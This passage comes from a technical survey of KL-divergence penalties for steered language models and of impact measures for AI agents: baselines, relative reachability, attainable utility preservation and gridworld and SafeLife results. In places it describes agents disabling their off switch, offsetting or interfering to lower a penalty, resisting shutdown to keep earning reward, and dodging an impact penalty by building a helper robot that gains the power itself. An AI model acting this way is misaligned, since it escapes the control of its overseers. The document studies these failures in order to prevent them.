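Both of these budgets put the reference policy first in the divergence, while RLHF puts the new policy first. The order hardly matters for small changes, because both orders have the same quadratic approximation. If a vector raises the score of one of two equally likely words by 0.5, the divergence is 0.031 nats with the reference policy first and 0.030 with the new policy first. If it raises the score by 3, the divergence is 0.86 nats with the reference policy first and 0.50 with the new policy first.

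The order matters most when steering brings out behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. Suppose the new policy gives a total probability of $\varepsilon$ to such outputs and scales down everything else by a factor of $1-\varepsilon$ to make room. With the reference policy first, the average runs over the outputs that the reference policy normally gives. All of them have lost the same share of their probability, so

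$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\approx-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

A budget of 0.1 nats lets the new policy move up to $\varepsilon=1-e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5%, of its probability to outputs that the reference policy practically never gives. This limit is the same whether those outputs used to appear once in a thousand runs or once in a billion.

When the new policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, the result depends on how rare the new outputs were under the reference policy. If the reference policy gave them a probability of one in a million, moving 9.5% of the probability to them gives a divergence of 1.0 nats, ten times the budget of 0.1 nats. That budget would allow moving only about 1.2%, and less if the outputs had been rarer.

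Sadeghi and Becker's largest KL budget is 0.0028 nats per token. With the reference policy as the first argument of the divergence, this budget lets the steered model give at most 0.28% probability to tokens the reference policy would never produce. A steered model that reached this limit at every token would produce at least one such token in more than half of all 300-token replies.

These are worst cases. Adding one vector to a model's activations cannot change its probabilities in arbitrary ways, so real vectors may fall far short of the limit. The figures are also averages over prompts, so they can hide a large change on a few prompts.

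Putting the reference policy first makes sense when the worry is damage to existing abilities, because the divergence is then infinite if a policy stops giving an answer that the reference policy sometimes gives. This order also predicted forgetting slightly better in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. The order used in RLHF is stricter about new destructive actions.

### KL penalties for steered models

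Other researchers have turned the same measurement into a penalty. An early example is *Steering Without Side Effects*, which studied vectors meant to make Llama-2-chat-7B more cautious. Vectors strong enough to improve safety also made the model's ordinary answers worse, in some cases by about as much as halving its pretraining compute would have.

KL-then-steer, the proposed remedy, first fine-tunes the model while adding randomly chosen vectors at random strengths to its activations. The fine-tuning penalises the steered model's KL divergence from the original, with the steered model as the first argument. Almost all the training questions are ordinary ones that need no steering. Once the model is deployed, operators add the safety vector only when a classifier flags a request as suspicious. The fine-tuning limits the damage when the classifier flags an innocent request by mistake. The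 best version prevented 44% of the attacks that had worked on the original model, and its score on a test of open-ended conversation fell by only 1.5%.

The training kept outputs close to the original on ordinary questions, but steering still changed them substantially on attack prompts, which look quite unlike the questions used in training. The method depends on the training not carrying over to attack prompts. The result also shows that a KL penalty on one set of prompts guarantees little about behavior on others, so an unwanted change could survive in the same way. A developer who adds this kind of penalty to other fine-tuning to confine its effects to the task would therefore need to include prompts that resemble the situations where a change would do harm.

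Entesari and colleagues instead penalize the divergence of the whole reply. To raise a reward, their method finds a separate vector $u_t$ for each position $t$ in the reply, working on one prompt at a time. It uses the RLHF objective but considers only policies that steering can produce. These generally do not include the reward-tilted reference, which is the optimum over all policies, so the vectors can only approximate it.

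The divergence of a whole reply is difficult to control directly. A vector at one position changes the next word, which changes the context for every later word and so the divergence there. Estimates of this indirect effect from sampled replies are very noisy. Entesari and colleagues therefore replace the divergence with a sum of Fisher approximations:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t^{\top}\bar F_t\,u_t$$

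Each matrix $\bar F_t$ is an average over texts sampled from the reference policy, so the program can estimate it once at the start and reuse it. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of this sum matches the gradient of the true divergence up to errors that shrink with the square of the vectors' size. The result holds only for small vectors and a fixed reply length, and it does not bound errors that build up over many rounds of optimisation.

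A small quadratic penalty also does not guarantee that a policy has stayed within a KL budget, because the true divergence at a single token can be larger or smaller than the penalty. Entesari and colleagues show that the penalty and the divergence are both below a constant times the squared length of the steering vector. Limiting the vector's length therefore guarantees a loose limit on the divergence at each token, even though length is a poor basis for comparing vectors.

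The method was tested on four models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, using human-preference and programming tasks. Its replies had the highest average reward in six of seven settings and were about as varied and coherent as those from best-of-$n$ sampling.

The vectors apply to a single reply, so they cannot affect the model's answers to other prompts. The penalty limits change in the same reply that the method is meant to improve, which makes it closer to the KL penalty in RLHF than to a budget on neutral prompts.

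### Testing the budget

*SteeringSafety*, by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of a KL budget in steering. They applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, targeting the models' refusal of harmful requests, their tendency to make things up, and their social biases. After steering one behaviour, they also measured the others, using 18 datasets in all.

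For each method, they searched over layers and strengths for the most effective setting, discarding any setting whose average divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1 nats. Repeating the search without this filter made steering more effective at changing refusals and reducing hallucination, but often more than doubled the off-target change.

The filter is therefore useful, but it can lower validation scores. Two of the methods for making Llama-3.1-8B stick to the information in its prompt scored about 0.65 without the filter, but only 0.43 and 0.49 with it. For one method of steering refusals in Gemma-2-2B, the filter rejected every setting.

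The filter seldom changed the settings that Siu and colleagues list. These settings cover 75 combinations of model, method and target, counting two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias separately. In 57 of these combinations, the search chose the same layer and strength with and without the filter, because the most effective setting was already within the budget. The budget therefore did not reduce off-target change in those cases.

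A good deal of off-target change remained even with the filter. The table gives its typical size as a root mean square, in percentage points, averaged over the three models. Social behaviours here include sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, claiming human traits and trying to prolong conversations.

| Steered behaviour | Social behaviours | Moral judgement | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
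| Refusal | 12.9 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
| Hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Most of these changes were for the worse. Steering refusals was the clearest case, with harmful changes accounting for 99% of the effect on social behaviours. Reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who tested a steered model only on reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes. The study is limited to small models and answers of at most 64 tokens, and Siu and colleagues do not know whether the results carry over to agents.

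They also tried limiting which prompts a vector acts on instead of how strongly it acts. This version has no KL filter, and the program adds the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts the vector is meant for. For refusals, this was as effective as unfiltered steering and caused about as little off-target change as filtered steering. It worked badly for bias because the bias test questions were too similar to ordinary instructions for the program to tell them apart.

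Ong and colleagues instead limited steering strength by stopping when the model's text began to break down. Their study shows how much can change while a model still writes normally, though it did not test a KL budget. They found roughly 22 to 33 off-target changes for each behaviour they steered. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random vectors moved scores by about 0.007. Most effects grew almost linearly with strength, which fits the Fisher approximation's prediction that weaker steering shrinks off-target changes without removing them.

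Ong and colleagues found that one pattern, mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects they measured. Roughly half of the significant effects remained after they removed it. A shift between elaborate and terse answers may be harmless, but it can use up as much of a KL budget as a change in how the model handles dangerous requests, and a single KL number doesn't distinguish the two.

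Ong and colleagues found that checking whether a new vector points in a similar direction to one for an important behaviour, such as refusal, fails to predict side effects on that behaviour. Steering one behaviour sometimes increased a second, while steering the second decreased the first, and no symmetric measure of similarity can predict both. A model of how the effect of steering travels through the network's layers, fitted entirely to unsteered text, worked better. It correctly predicted whether a major off-target change would be an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78% of the cases it flagged.

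Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, similarly predicted disturbances inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, counted how many other features changed in later layers, and divided that count by the size of the effect on the model's output scores. Properties calculated before steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembled those of other features, helped predict this ratio. In GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B, features predicted to be clean did disturb fewer others on new text, relative to their effect on the output scores. The most informative properties varied between models, so a developer would have to refit the forecast for each one.

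## What impact measures compare, and with what

KL penalties and budgets limit changes in a model's behaviour. An impact measure limits changes in the agent's surroundings, including ones the designer didn't think to list. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) divide a complete reward into a part for the task and a part for everything else. Designers usually get the first part roughly right, because the task is why they built the agent. The second part is much harder to write down, so a penalty on change serves as a crude substitute. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the aim as having the agent do its task and "do nothing else".

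Designers also want to be able to change their minds. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that correcting a faulty reward achieves little if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that people will later want other tasks done in the same place, such as putting flowers in a vase, which a robot can never do if it has broken the vase.

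A ban on irreversible changes would be too strict because it would rule out ordinary tasks such as making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Most impact measures therefore penalize change instead of forbidding it, so the agent can still make a change when the task is worth the penalty.

### Worlds with and without the AI

An early proposal, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), compared probability distributions. It gave the AI the utility $U=u-\mu R$, where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ determines how heavily impact is penalized. It capped $u$ but not $R$, so that success at the task could never offset unlimited impact.

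The definition of $R$ uses a thought experiment in which the signal to switch on the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. $R$ compares the probable future given $X$ with the probable future given $\neg X$, where the AI stays off.

The two futures always differ in some detail, if only in the positions of atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each possible world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the measure is the largest change in the probability of any such list:

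$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\big|$$

Hopefully, an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of these variables. Using probabilities also avoids penalizing the AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter, who then decides a very close election. The effect is large, but if the AI couldn't predict it, the probability of each result hardly changes.

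Armstrong and Levinstein rejected KL divergence for this comparison because it is infinite. Worlds in which the AI is on have probability one given $X$ and zero given $\neg X$. They suggested looking for a bounded divergence instead. Leaving out the switch and comparing only the coarse variables could make the KL divergence finite, provided that every list of values possible with the AI is also possible without it. Their impact measure already compared probability distributions two years before Ziegler and colleagues applied a KL penalty to language models, but the distributions were over states of the world rather than the agent's actions.

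Such a broad measure could also rule out useful work, such as deflecting an asteroid, which changes the future enormously. Armstrong and Levinstein's solution uses two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate for aiming a laser at the asteroid. The designers penalise each AI only for its impact in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so neither AI is penalised for giving the right coordinate. The scheme fails if either AI can find out that the other is on.

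### Baselines

Later work replaced these distributions with a comparison of particular states. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent the reward

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation measure and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Lindner and colleagues organise their review around the choice of baseline, deviation measure and penalty strength.

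The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works well if only the agent changes the environment. In a gridworld called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. Eating the dish moves the world away from its starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. On the company server, an agent with this baseline might stop staff from saving new files.

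The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. To end the penalty, the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. The agent on the server could likewise free some space, collect its reward and then fill the disk with junk.

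Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing for that one step. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the vase stays whole if the agent does nothing, so putting it back brings no benefit.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that step, can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the comparison shows no difference at either point. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates doing nothing for some time from both the state after the action and the state after inaction, then compares the two futures.

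In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues found a case that rollouts handle badly. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In the original inaction baseline, the vase stays whole, so closing the door lowers the penalty. Closing the door is a desirable kind of offsetting, so they now recommended the original baseline. To discourage the undesirable kind, they suggested rewarding every state in which the task is complete, for example every state in which the rescued vase is whole.

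Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore side effects in those states. Some tasks also have no single point of completion, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph to work out which changes follow from reaching the goal. The agent would have to leave those changes alone but could undo any others. They don't offer a version of this for tasks without a goal state.

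All of these baselines work poorly for a self-driving car. The starting state is a poor comparison because the trip is meant to change the car's location. Under stepwise inaction, doing nothing on a winding road leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The original inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define an equivalent for every task.

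Researchers also disagree about what a baseline should represent. Krakovna and colleagues say it should be what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the agent is held responsible only for what it causes. Lindner and colleagues say it should be a safe policy. The case of the car favours the second view, since an agent driving a car is responsible for a crash that it causes by doing nothing.

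### Deviation measures

A gridworld with a single corridor of four squares is enough to compare the main deviation measures. The agent starts in the first square, and a box sits in the second. The agent can push the box but not pull it. Its task is to reach the second square, which takes one push. A second, unnecessary push would wedge the box against the end wall.

One possible measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

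$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes slower routes count for less. With $\gamma=1$, reachability is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from $x$ to $y$. The unreachability measure is $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$. In the corridor, the first push makes the starting state unreachable, so the score is 1 after one push and still 1 after two. Once an agent has incurred the maximum penalty, the measure gives it no incentive to avoid further damage, such as wedging a box or breaking another hundred vases.

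Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead averages the loss of reachability over all $m$ possible states $z$:

$$d_{\mathrm{RR}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\max\big(0,\;R(s'_t;z)-R(s_t;z)\big)$$

The agent and the box have six possible arrangements. The agent can reach all six from the start, five after one push and three after two. With $\gamma=1$, the score is therefore 1/6 after one push and 1/2 after two, so the second push now adds a penalty of its own.

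Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachability with the ability to achieve auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the greatest discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. Turner and colleagues defined the penalised reward as

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

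$R(s,a)$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ the strength. The denominator stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Take three auxiliary goals for the corridor, which are to have the box in the second, third or fourth square. Each goal is worth 1 once the box is there and 10% less for every step still needed:

| State | Box in square 2 | Box in square 3 | Box in square 4 |
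|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| After one push | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| After two pushes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first push changes these values by a total of 1.19. Dividing by 2.71, the sum of the first row, gives a penalty of $0.44\lambda$. The second push changes them by 1.1, and dividing by 1.9 gives $0.58\lambda$.

AUP also penalises gains in ability, for example when a push brings the box closer to the fourth square. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. A switched-off agent can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch makes almost every goal easier to achieve, and a measure that counts only losses would not discourage that. The drawback is that penalising gains also discourages improvements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes access to the off switch an auxiliary goal and ranks the task below its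 safety terms.

The penalty depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. Without the goal for the third square, the penalty for the second push would be only $0.11\lambda$, although the push wedges the box just as firmly. Turner and colleagues avoided choosing goals by hand by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1 for each goal. They found that five such goals were enough in a gridworld with a crate. Their explanation is that the values of different goals are correlated, because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once.

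The future-task approach uses a reward instead of a penalty. If nothing in the world happens at random, the extra reward in state $s_T$ is

$$r_{\mathrm{aux}}(s_T,s'_T)=\beta\,D(s_T)\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(n_i,\,n'_i)}$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that people will want task $i$ next, and $n_i$ and $n'_i$ are the numbers of steps needed to complete it from the agent's state and from the baseline state. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. Because the reward uses the larger of $n_i$ and $n'_i$, the agent gains nothing from making a task easier than it would have been by default, so it has no reason to save the sushi for a future task. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic world, this reward creates no incentive to interfere.

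If the three positions of the box are equally likely future tasks, the sum in the formula is 0.90 at the start, 0.57 after one push and 0.27 after two. Discounted relative reachability gives the same losses for these tasks, 0.33 after one push and 0.63 after two. Krakovna and colleagues showed that the two methods create the same incentives in any deterministic world.

On the company server, these measures can distinguish clearing caches from deleting the only copy of last month's accounts, because only the accounts are irreplaceable. Their scores don't depend on how often a reference policy would have deleted the accounts.

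### Choosing the strength

The corridor also shows why $\lambda$ can be hard to set. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for reaching the second square, and a faulty proxy reward adds 0.3 points for the second push, with no discount on either. Every $\lambda$ between 0.52 and 2.28 then makes the agent push exactly once. If the second push earns 1.5 points instead, no value of $\lambda$ makes it push exactly once. Above about 2.46 the agent does nothing, and below that it pushes twice.

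Armstrong and Levinstein warned about jumps of this kind. A designer who starts with a very strong penalty and lowers it gradually, hoping the agent will do something useful, might find that the first thing it does is dangerous. Turner and colleagues were more optimistic, because this procedure seemed to work in their gridworld with the crate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength while the agent runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

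### Results in gridworlds

In a 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues paired each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. The last two measures both worked well with the stepwise inaction baseline in all three main gridworlds. Unreachability failed with every baseline in a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner. In the Sushi gridworld, penalising the agent with relative reachability or attainable utility was worse than no penalty when the baseline was the starting state. The agent scored 0 with either penalty and 0.8 without one, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour.

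For each penalty, the researchers tried eight strengths and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. Real designers can't choose a strength this way because they can't calculate that score. A designer who could calculate it could use it as the reward directly.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability and with weaker versions of AUP in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

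| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

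Relative reachability used the original inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used AUP's baseline and also counted gains. The table is therefore good evidence for those two choices, but not for using auxiliary goals instead of reachability.

The version of AUP in the table looks nine steps ahead. A simpler version without rollouts failed the off-switch test. To see why, suppose that somebody will switch off the agent in two steps and that the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now gains only 1 point compared with disabling it one step later. It gains $1/(1-\gamma)$ compared with actually being switched off, which is 250 points at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used.

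Krakovna and colleagues tested the future tasks method in 2020. Their exact version avoided all side effects and interference in the four gridworlds small enough for it. It ran out of memory in a fifth, which had three boxes and three coins. There, a neural network that approximated the method averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without an extra reward. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state also had 3, because collecting a coin is itself irreversible.

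### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. A small disturbance can spread a long way. The paper noted that impact measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks in which the agent creates grey cells or removes red ones. The reward ignores the green cells, so any damage to them is a side effect. The side-effect score is the distance between the final pattern of green cells and the pattern that would have formed without the agent.

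Random rewards for individual states are impractical in a world with billions of states, so the researchers had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how to increase it, then learned the task with a penalty on changes in its ability to increase it. In most cases the researchers averaged results over 20 training runs per task, and they tested agents in the same environments they had trained in.

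| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells, while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

Turner and colleagues also tried a much simpler penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP in two tasks, removing red cells and creating grey cells among more green ones, but it earned less reward in all four. In three of the tasks, hardly anything changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state is a good baseline. In the fourth, where yellow cells appeared at random, the simple penalty usually left the agent wandering without earning reward.

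A single auxiliary goal worked, which is impressive because it was learned without any information about green cells. Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain why it worked. In the small gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife AUP did poorly with more than two. A higher final penalty strength made the agent more cautious, and beyond a certain point the agent stopped moving.

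### Objections and replies

Lindner and colleagues argue that the amount of change is a poor guide to harm. In one example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of oxygen. A stronger penalty only shuts the plant down, and a weaker one leaves the preference for toxic waste in place. The same penalty would discourage the plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. Auxiliary goals could reflect what people value, but somebody would then have to specify those values, which impact measures were meant to make unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues also propose, more modestly, treating a high score as a signal to ask a human for feedback.

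Another objection is that in a chaotic environment, where moving an arm may eventually change the weather, almost every action leads to a world very different from the baseline. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting, while a weak one may allow both the harmless changes and a hurricane. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing coarser variables, which helps, but the weather affects those too.

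Lindner and colleagues therefore suggest returning to probabilities. A measure could compare the distribution of states under the agent's actions with the distribution under the baseline, averaging over all other disturbances, instead of comparing one actual future with one imagined future. As of 2021, they knew of no working method that did this.

Comparing averages can hide an agent's effects, as an example from Krakovna and colleagues shows. Suppose a person enters a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the others. If the agent instead always stops the person, but breaks the vase itself in one-ninth of the other cases, the vase still breaks 10% of the time. A comparison of probabilities for the vase then gives a score of zero, although the agent has changed what happened in 20% of cases. Krakovna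 and colleagues would prefer to compare each outcome with what would have happened under the same random events, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

Inaction rollouts also have a weakness, because they assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues point out that the measure would then penalize a jumping robot for a fall, even if the robot had planned its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

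An agent may also be able to gain power without raising its score. In an example from online discussions of AUP, a robot must reach a distant blue button. Devices along the way would let it teleport anywhere, which is more power than the designers want it to have. They add an auxiliary goal worth 100 points for reaching a red button that is accessible only by teleporting. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving from two steps away from a device to one step away raises the value of this goal from 72.9 to 81. AUP penalizes the robot for the increase, so it stays away from the devices.

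But suppose the robot can build a second robot with the same task. As long as the first robot stays two steps from a device, its ability to reach the red button does not change, so building incurs no penalty. It can then do nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the second robot teleports to the blue button. Even if the second robot inherits the penalty, the formula measures only what the first robot could achieve.

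One reply is that a powerful helper would change the first robot's ability to achieve many other goals, so a richer set of auxiliary goals might impose a large penalty for building one. The counterargument is that the helper could cancel those changes, for example by damaging the first robot's arms, and that a set of goals rich enough to prevent this might stop the agent from doing anything. Turner has also proposed penalising gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own task. This targets power more directly, but critics object that it gives up protection against ordinary side effects, since breaking a vase unrelated to the task would not be penalised.

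## Whether a KL penalty counts as an impact measure

The argument for counting a KL penalty as an impact measure has three premises:

1. A KL penalty has the parts of an impact measure. Its baseline is what the reference policy would do from here, its deviation measure is the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and its strength is $\beta$.
2. If a policy's actions diverge little from the reference policy's, its effects diverge little too.
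3. The reference policy is acceptably safe.

If all three hold, a policy with a small divergence should cause few side effects that the reference policy would not. The baseline and the strength match, and a theorem supports one version of the claim about effects. The deviation measure is the weak point because it depends on how probable an action is and not on what the action does.

### Baseline, strength and deviation

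*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the KL divergence between two policies by comparing what they would do next in each situation the new policy reaches. A KL penalty therefore most resembles the stepwise inaction baseline, with the reference policy in place of doing nothing.

This replacement helps with tasks such as driving, where doing nothing is unsafe. Lindner and colleagues suggested designing a safe baseline from expert knowledge, but warned that this takes time and isn't always feasible. A developer who fine-tunes a language model already has a candidate baseline, which is the model before fine-tuning.

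As with the stepwise baseline, an agent under a KL penalty gains nothing by undoing its task afterwards, but it also has no particular reason to repair any damage. Once the agent on the company server has deleted the only copy of a file, the penalty compares its next actions with what the reference policy would do on a server without that file, which might be just to report that the job is done.

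Unlike a penalty measured from an inaction baseline, a KL penalty can be large for a policy that does nothing. If the reference policy refuses the task in 1% of runs and deletes the backups in another 1%, a new policy that always refuses has a divergence of 4.6 nats, the same as one that always deletes the backups.

The strength $\beta$ can be interpreted in the same ways as $\lambda$, the strength of an impact measure's penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as controlling how far the agent may move from a prior, or as the Lagrange multiplier on a constraint, and both descriptions fit $\beta$. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret $\lambda$ as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be misspecified, and a developer could choose $\beta$ based on the same kind of belief.

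The deviation measures differ much more. Relative reachability and attainable utility depend on what an action makes possible or rules out, while the log ratio depends on how unlikely the action is under the reference policy. In the corridor with the box, the second push wedges the box against the wall. The penalty for a new policy that always makes that push is 0.69 nats if the reference policy makes it half the time and 13.8 nats if the reference policy makes it once in a million times, even though the box is equally stuck in both cases.

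Applying KL divergence to states instead of actions does not remove this difference. Todorov's formulation of optimal control measures the size of an action as the KL divergence between the distributions of next states with control and under the passive dynamics, meaning what the system does when left alone. This combines an inaction baseline with the deviation measure from RLHF. But breaking a vase and turning it around would still receive the same penalty if both were equally unlikely to happen without the agent.

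### Probability ratios and expected values

KL divergence belongs to a family called $f$-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, and choosing $f(t)=t\ln t$ gives KL divergence. Integral probability metrics instead compare expected values. *Optimal Bounds between $f$-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) defines them as the largest difference in expectation over a chosen set $\mathcal{G}$ of functions:

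$$d_{\mathcal{G}}(P,Q)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\big|\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\big|$$

According to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), the two families overlap only at total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

A probability ratio carries no information about what the outcome is. Suppose the agent on the server now deletes backups in 36% of runs instead of 1%, a divergence of about 1 nat. The divergence would be the same if the agent were emptying a bin of worthless files instead. With an integral probability metric, we can let $g$ be the value of the files left on the server. The expected value of $g$ falls by about £3,500 if the backups are worth £10,000, but does not change if the deleted files are worthless.

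Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, raise a similar objection to the KL penalty in RLHF. They imagine a reference policy that describes a picture as "cat", one new policy that prefers "kitten" and another that prefers "table". If neither new policy shares any words with the reference, the KL divergence is infinite for both, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL, is also the same for both. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, given a distance between each pair of words. With distances based on meaning, it is smaller for the "kitten" policy than for the "table" policy.

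The Wasserstein distance is an integral probability metric when its transport costs form a distance. Na and colleagues used an approximation of it as the penalty in RLHF and got better results than with KL and other $f$-divergences. But similarity between words is a poor guide to the effects of commands. Two commands can delete files with almost identical names, even though one file is a spare copy and the other is the only copy.

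Armstrong and Levinstein proposed impact measures of both types. One compares expected utilities with the AI switched on ($X$) and off ($\neg X$) over a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions. Leaving out some background facts, the formula is

$$R=\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\big|\mathbb{E}[u\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[u\mid\neg X]\big|$$

This is an integral probability metric on possible futures. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted $\mathcal{U}$ to include approximations of everything humans might care about, along with many other utilities in case they had missed something.

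Armstrong and Levinstein's other proposal treats an AI as low-impact if it is hard to detect. A reasoner receives random pieces of data about the world, perhaps 50 years later, and has to work out whether anyone switched on the AI. The more data the reasoner needs before one answer is ten times better supported than the other, the lower the impact. KL divergence similarly measures the average evidence, in nats, that a run of the new policy provides about which policy produced it. At 0.99 nats per run, an observer needs two or three runs on average to reach odds of ten to one. But this observer sees the agent's actions, including its choice of words, whereas the reasoner sees only what is left in the world decades later.

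AUP also resembles an integral probability metric. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes its penalty as a distance between two profiles, each listing how well the agent could achieve every auxiliary goal. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on the current state, the difference for goal $i$ is

$$Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid s,a}\big[V_i(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid s,\varnothing}\big[V_i(s')\big]\Big)$$

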